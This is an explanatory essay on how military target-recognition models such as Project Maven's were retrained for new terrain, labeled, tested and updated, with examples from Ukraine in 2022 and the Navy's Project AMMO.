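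The team had expected each round of relabeling, retraining and reinstalling to take a long time, but Floyd said it took about a day or less. This was possible partly because drones were already filming the area every day, users cooperated with the developers (at least at first), and analysts could see most of the mistakes.

### One model for each region

Floyd also said in 2018 that Maven would have algorithms tailored to different geographic regions. This was sensible because retraining a model for a new region can make it less accurate in the old one.

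The made-up detector that scored each patch of ground as 0.4 × shape + 0.6 × contrast shows how this happens. It needed a score above 0.5 to draw a box, so it missed the tank on dark forest soil (shape 0.8, contrast 0.1). Suppose engineers retrain it on forest images alone. Contrast is useless there, so the weights move to:

score = 0.9 × shape + 0.1 × contrast

After retraining, the forest tank scores 0.73 and the detector draws a box around it. But the detector now misses a tank seen through desert dust, with a blurred outline (shape 0.4) and strong contrast (0.9). That tank scored 0.70 with the old weights and scores 0.45 with the new ones. The retraining data contained no desert images to stop the weights from shifting away from contrast.

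A model retrained on new images can lose accuracy on the old ones, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix old images in with the new. But if the new images cover only some vehicle types, the model can get worse at recognizing the others in the new conditions. In Shaya's radar experiments, adding images of 30 vehicle types from a new angle cut accuracy on ten other types at that angle by more than half. A team that collects snow images only of tanks could likewise end up with a model that mistakes trucks in snow for tanks.

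Separate regional models avoid some of this, since the desert version stays unchanged while engineers work on the jungle version, but someone has to maintain them all. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the military cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021–22. At 10,000 labeled images each, two dozen algorithms would need 240,000 images and 1,500 would need 15 million, though many could share images.

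Replacing the supplier is sometimes easier than repairing the model. Probasco describes how ECS Federal, a defense contractor, used feedback from soldiers to bring companies into the Maven effort and to drop others. At least 21 companies took part. The Army's contract set goals instead of fixed requirements, so the corps could change what it asked for every 90 days. If the contract had specified a desert detector in detail, the corps would have had difficulty changing the order to a snow detector in February 2022.

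### The recovery in Ukraine

Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The models it relied on had been trained on desert imagery, and their detection scores had dropped to between 10% and 30%.

For the retraining, the Americans arranged for more satellite coverage, then sent the vendors images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. These images were convenient training material because they showed many Russian vehicles from above, in the right season, and labelers could be fairly sure what the vehicles were.

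The training data was also rather narrow. A model trained mostly on images of vehicles standing nose to tail on a road may learn to rely on the road as a cue, and then miss a single tank at the edge of a wood. Testing it on other images of the same column wouldn't reveal this. The test would need images of tanks in other places, and few labeled ones may have been available in the first weeks. There is no public account of what the vendors tested on.

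Manson told Bateman that the effort involved retraining the algorithms "overnight", while in The Wire China she said that the scores "started to come back up" but "that took time". Both accounts are plausible, because one training run can finish overnight, but collecting new images requires satellite passes and clear skies, and the first retrained version is seldom good enough. She gives no dates for the recovery and doesn't say what level the scores reached. The corps was frequently sending tips to the Ukrainians by May, which suggests a delay of weeks at most, although not all of those tips came from the vision models.

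The models still made many false detections after retraining. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it was producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometer. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometers would produce 1,000 incorrect detections. An analyst who spent five seconds on each would need 83 minutes to dismiss them.

#### Why the first days matter most

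An attacking army is easiest to find while it is moving, because its vehicles are on roads, in groups and often uncovered. After a few weeks, the survivors have dug in. Suppose 500 vehicles a day come into view during the first week of an invasion and 100 a day after that, and a model finds 20% of them before retraining and 60% afterward. If the retrained model arrives after one day, the unit finds 1,900 of the 3,500 vehicles that week. If it arrives after seven days, the unit finds 700. With the six-day delay, the unit would find 1,200 fewer vehicles, compared with 240 fewer if the same delay came a month later.

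Lost detections matter more early in an attack, because early strikes can decide whether it succeeds. Russia had pulled its forces back from Kyiv by early April 2022, so a model that took six weeks to repair would not have been ready before that battle ended. Manson argues in The Wire China that the military wants AI largely to speed up the opening days of a war, when its models are least likely to have been trained on images of the enemy's equipment in the local terrain.

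The delay could, in principle, have been avoided. Nobody could photograph the column before it set out, but American intelligence had predicted the invasion, and Russian armor had spent much of that winter massing near the border in plain view of satellites. Repairing the model quickly was useful, but it would have been better to prepare it before the war by collecting and labeling images of snowy Russian tanks in January.

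### Who labels the images

Maven's first labelers were volunteers from the armed services. Manson told The Wire China that they weren't good enough or consistent enough, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the imagery. Floyd was much more positive in 2018, when C4ISRNET quoted him telling an audience that some of the best labelers were airmen who spent their first three or four months of service on the work while waiting for their security clearances. Some groups may well have been good, but when labelers leave as soon as their clearances arrive, new ones have to be trained every few months.

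Inconsistent labels can keep analysts from seeing real targets. Suppose labelers see many similar pictures of a half-buried tank, and only seven in ten mark it as a tank. A well-trained model will tend to give such tanks a score of about 0.7, since that is the share labeled as tanks. An analyst whose display threshold is 0.8 won't see them. More training on the same labels won't fix this, because the model has learned them correctly. The labelers need a written rule for half-buried tanks, and somebody has to check that they follow it.

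The team then tried a series of commercial labeling companies, with mixed success. Manson says that labeling still has problems and that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone. That is ten times the roughly $70 million that Allen gave as the price of all of Project Maven in 2017. The stated value of such a contract is often a ceiling on spending, and Manson doesn't say how many labels the agency expects for the money.

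Analysts' ordinary work could supply labels much more cheaply. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System's interface lets people validate labels made by other Maven systems. Every confirmed box is a possible training example, but labels that start from the model's own boxes can repeat its mistakes. Suppose analysts confirm the 30 boxes from the hypothetical model that found only 30 of 100 tanks in snow, and engineers use those images for retraining. The other 70 tanks are in the same images without labels. Standard detector training treats anything unlabeled as background, so the model would be trained to classify those 70 tanks as background. The retrained model could easily be worse than the old one.

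Labeling training images as in an audit avoids this problem. People search whole images without seeing the boxes, though they will miss some tanks too.

### Collecting ships before a war

The Pentagon's work on recognizing Chinese ships is the clearest attempt to do the slow steps of retraining in peacetime. The effort began in 2023 and gathered a huge amount of vessel imagery. Manson told Hendrix that she understands it is still the strongest collection of its kind.

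When the team tried to collect data for a submarine-hunting algorithm, it discovered that the Navy's P-8 patrol planes wiped their hard drives after every mission. The Navy resisted at first but eventually supplied the data, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, infrared systems, destroyers, buoys and dhows. One defense official said that the Americans were "basically watching" the Chinese military all the time to get training data. Changing the wiping rule presumably cost far less than flying the missions again.

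The variety of cameras should help, because a destroyer looks different when photographed from a port, an aircraft or a low boat in a swell. But every image shows the Chinese fleet in peacetime. In a war, its crews might repaint or cover ships, turn off lights or sail in unfamiliar formations, and damage would also change how ships look. The collection also doesn't make it easier to install a repaired algorithm on different manufacturers' drones, a problem that had already delayed the first versions.

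When engineers have no real images, they can render a computer model, such as a ship in rough water, or alter existing pictures to imitate new light and weather. Simple alterations help only partly. In the Swedish snow tests, training on recolored and rotated copies raised one detector's recall by 14.5 points with almost no collection work, but the detector still missed more than half the cars. Rendered images can show objects that nobody has photographed, but a model can also learn quirks of the rendering, such as edges that are too clean. Rendered images are most useful for preparing a first version of the model before real pictures arrive.

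### From six months to a few days

Project AMMO, run by the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology), has published some of the clearest figures on repair time. The project concerns uncrewed underwater vehicles that search for targets such as mines. The problem resembles Maven's in the Philippines. Alex Campbell, the unit's Navy lead, said in a customer story from the vendor Latent AI that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii.

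ExecutiveBiz reports that five companies won agreements in the fall of 2022 to build prototype tools. *Arize Ai*, the Defense Innovation Unit's catalog page for one of the products, says the tools have to cover monitoring a model after release, getting data off the vehicle, retraining the model, and preparing it for the vehicle's own processor. That product also groups similar images, so developers can notice a cluster that doesn't match any known target without going through every picture.

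The Navy tried the tools at an exercise in the fall of 2023. They cut the time for a model update by 97%, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Verdict dates the public announcement to June 17, 2024. In *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, Domino Data Lab, one of the five vendors, claims that retraining went from 12 months to six days, and deployment to the vehicles from six months to six days. The deployment claim matches the official 97% cut, but the 12-month retraining figure is the vendor's own.

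According to Domino Data Lab, updates had been so slow because the Navy tied them to the hardware maintenance schedule, and a vehicle had to surface before it could get new software. Much of the six months was therefore probably spent waiting, and the Navy could cut that time without making any single step faster. Other programs with slow updates might check for similar waits before they buy more computers.

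The published repair times don't all measure the same work.

| Model | Reported time | What the time covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's first deployment, 2017 | Six updates in about eight days | Updates during a trial | Government Executive |
| Maven's first deployment, as Floyd described it | Six updates in five days | Relabeling, retraining and reinstalling | C4ISRNET |
| 18th Airborne exercises | 90 days | A full round of development, testing, feedback and production | Probasco |
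| Ukraine, 2022 | "Overnight" | Retraining | Bateman and Manson |
| AMMO, 2023 | A few days, down from six months | A model update | Defense Daily |

Only the first row includes an accuracy figure. AMMO's 97% is a measure of update time, and the public announcements don't include how many more targets the updated models found. An update completed in six days could still raise recall only slightly, for example from 50% to 52%.

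Linchpin has published no repair times. It began in the Army's program for TITAN, a ground station that gathers data from space, air and ground sensors. Patel told DefenseScoop that having every program build its own production line for models would be unaffordable, so Linchpin would provide one for everybody. Until the Army had standardized its data, teams would go from program to program collecting it by hand. European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's New Project Linchpin* (2025) describes a pipeline that continuously monitors models in use and refines them with feedback from users.

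Sharing one line should save money on computers and engineers, but Patel seems too optimistic about sharing the models themselves. He said that the Army could take a radar model built for TITAN and "just tweak and optimize" it for an aircraft's sensor. In radar tests by Liu and colleagues, a change of viewing angle alone cut the best accuracy by more than half. Adapting a model to a new angle will probably take many new images, and collecting images was the step Linchpin was finding hardest.

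The Army has since begun to reorganize the project. Minadeo (2025), in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*, reported that it would probably get a new name and become part of the Army's next-generation command network. Officials working on that network want soldiers to be able to adjust models in the field, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, which would avoid sending the models back to the developer. But according to the same article, storage and computing power are far scarcer at the front than at headquarters, and a unit in contact with the enemy has little time to label images. Separate adjustments would also leave the Army with several versions of a model, and a fix made in one might be missing from the others.

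### Testing a model that keeps changing

Every retrained version needs its own test, so six updates in eight days would mean six tests. Each test needs 100 labeled targets, 50 from the old region and 50 from the new one. The team can reuse the same 100 to save labeling, but then it starts to choose versions that happen to suit those targets.

Choosing the version that scores best on a small test set can make retraining look more effective than it was. Suppose all six versions have a true recall of 60%, and the team scores each on 50 targets. Chance typically moves a score by about 7 points either way. If the scores vary independently, the best of the six will average about 69%, and a team that picks that version will report a 9-point improvement that doesn't exist. The false gain is smaller when the versions mostly miss the same targets. The team can remove the problem by testing its chosen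 version on a second set of targets, kept back until it has made its choice.

Much of the testing can happen after a retrained model is installed, which reduces the conflict between speed and testing. For the first few days, a unit can run the old and new versions side by side and review only the images where their detections differ. If the new version marks a truck that the old one did not, or misses a tank that the old one found, an analyst can check the image to see which version is right. These images are also the most useful ones to label for the next update.
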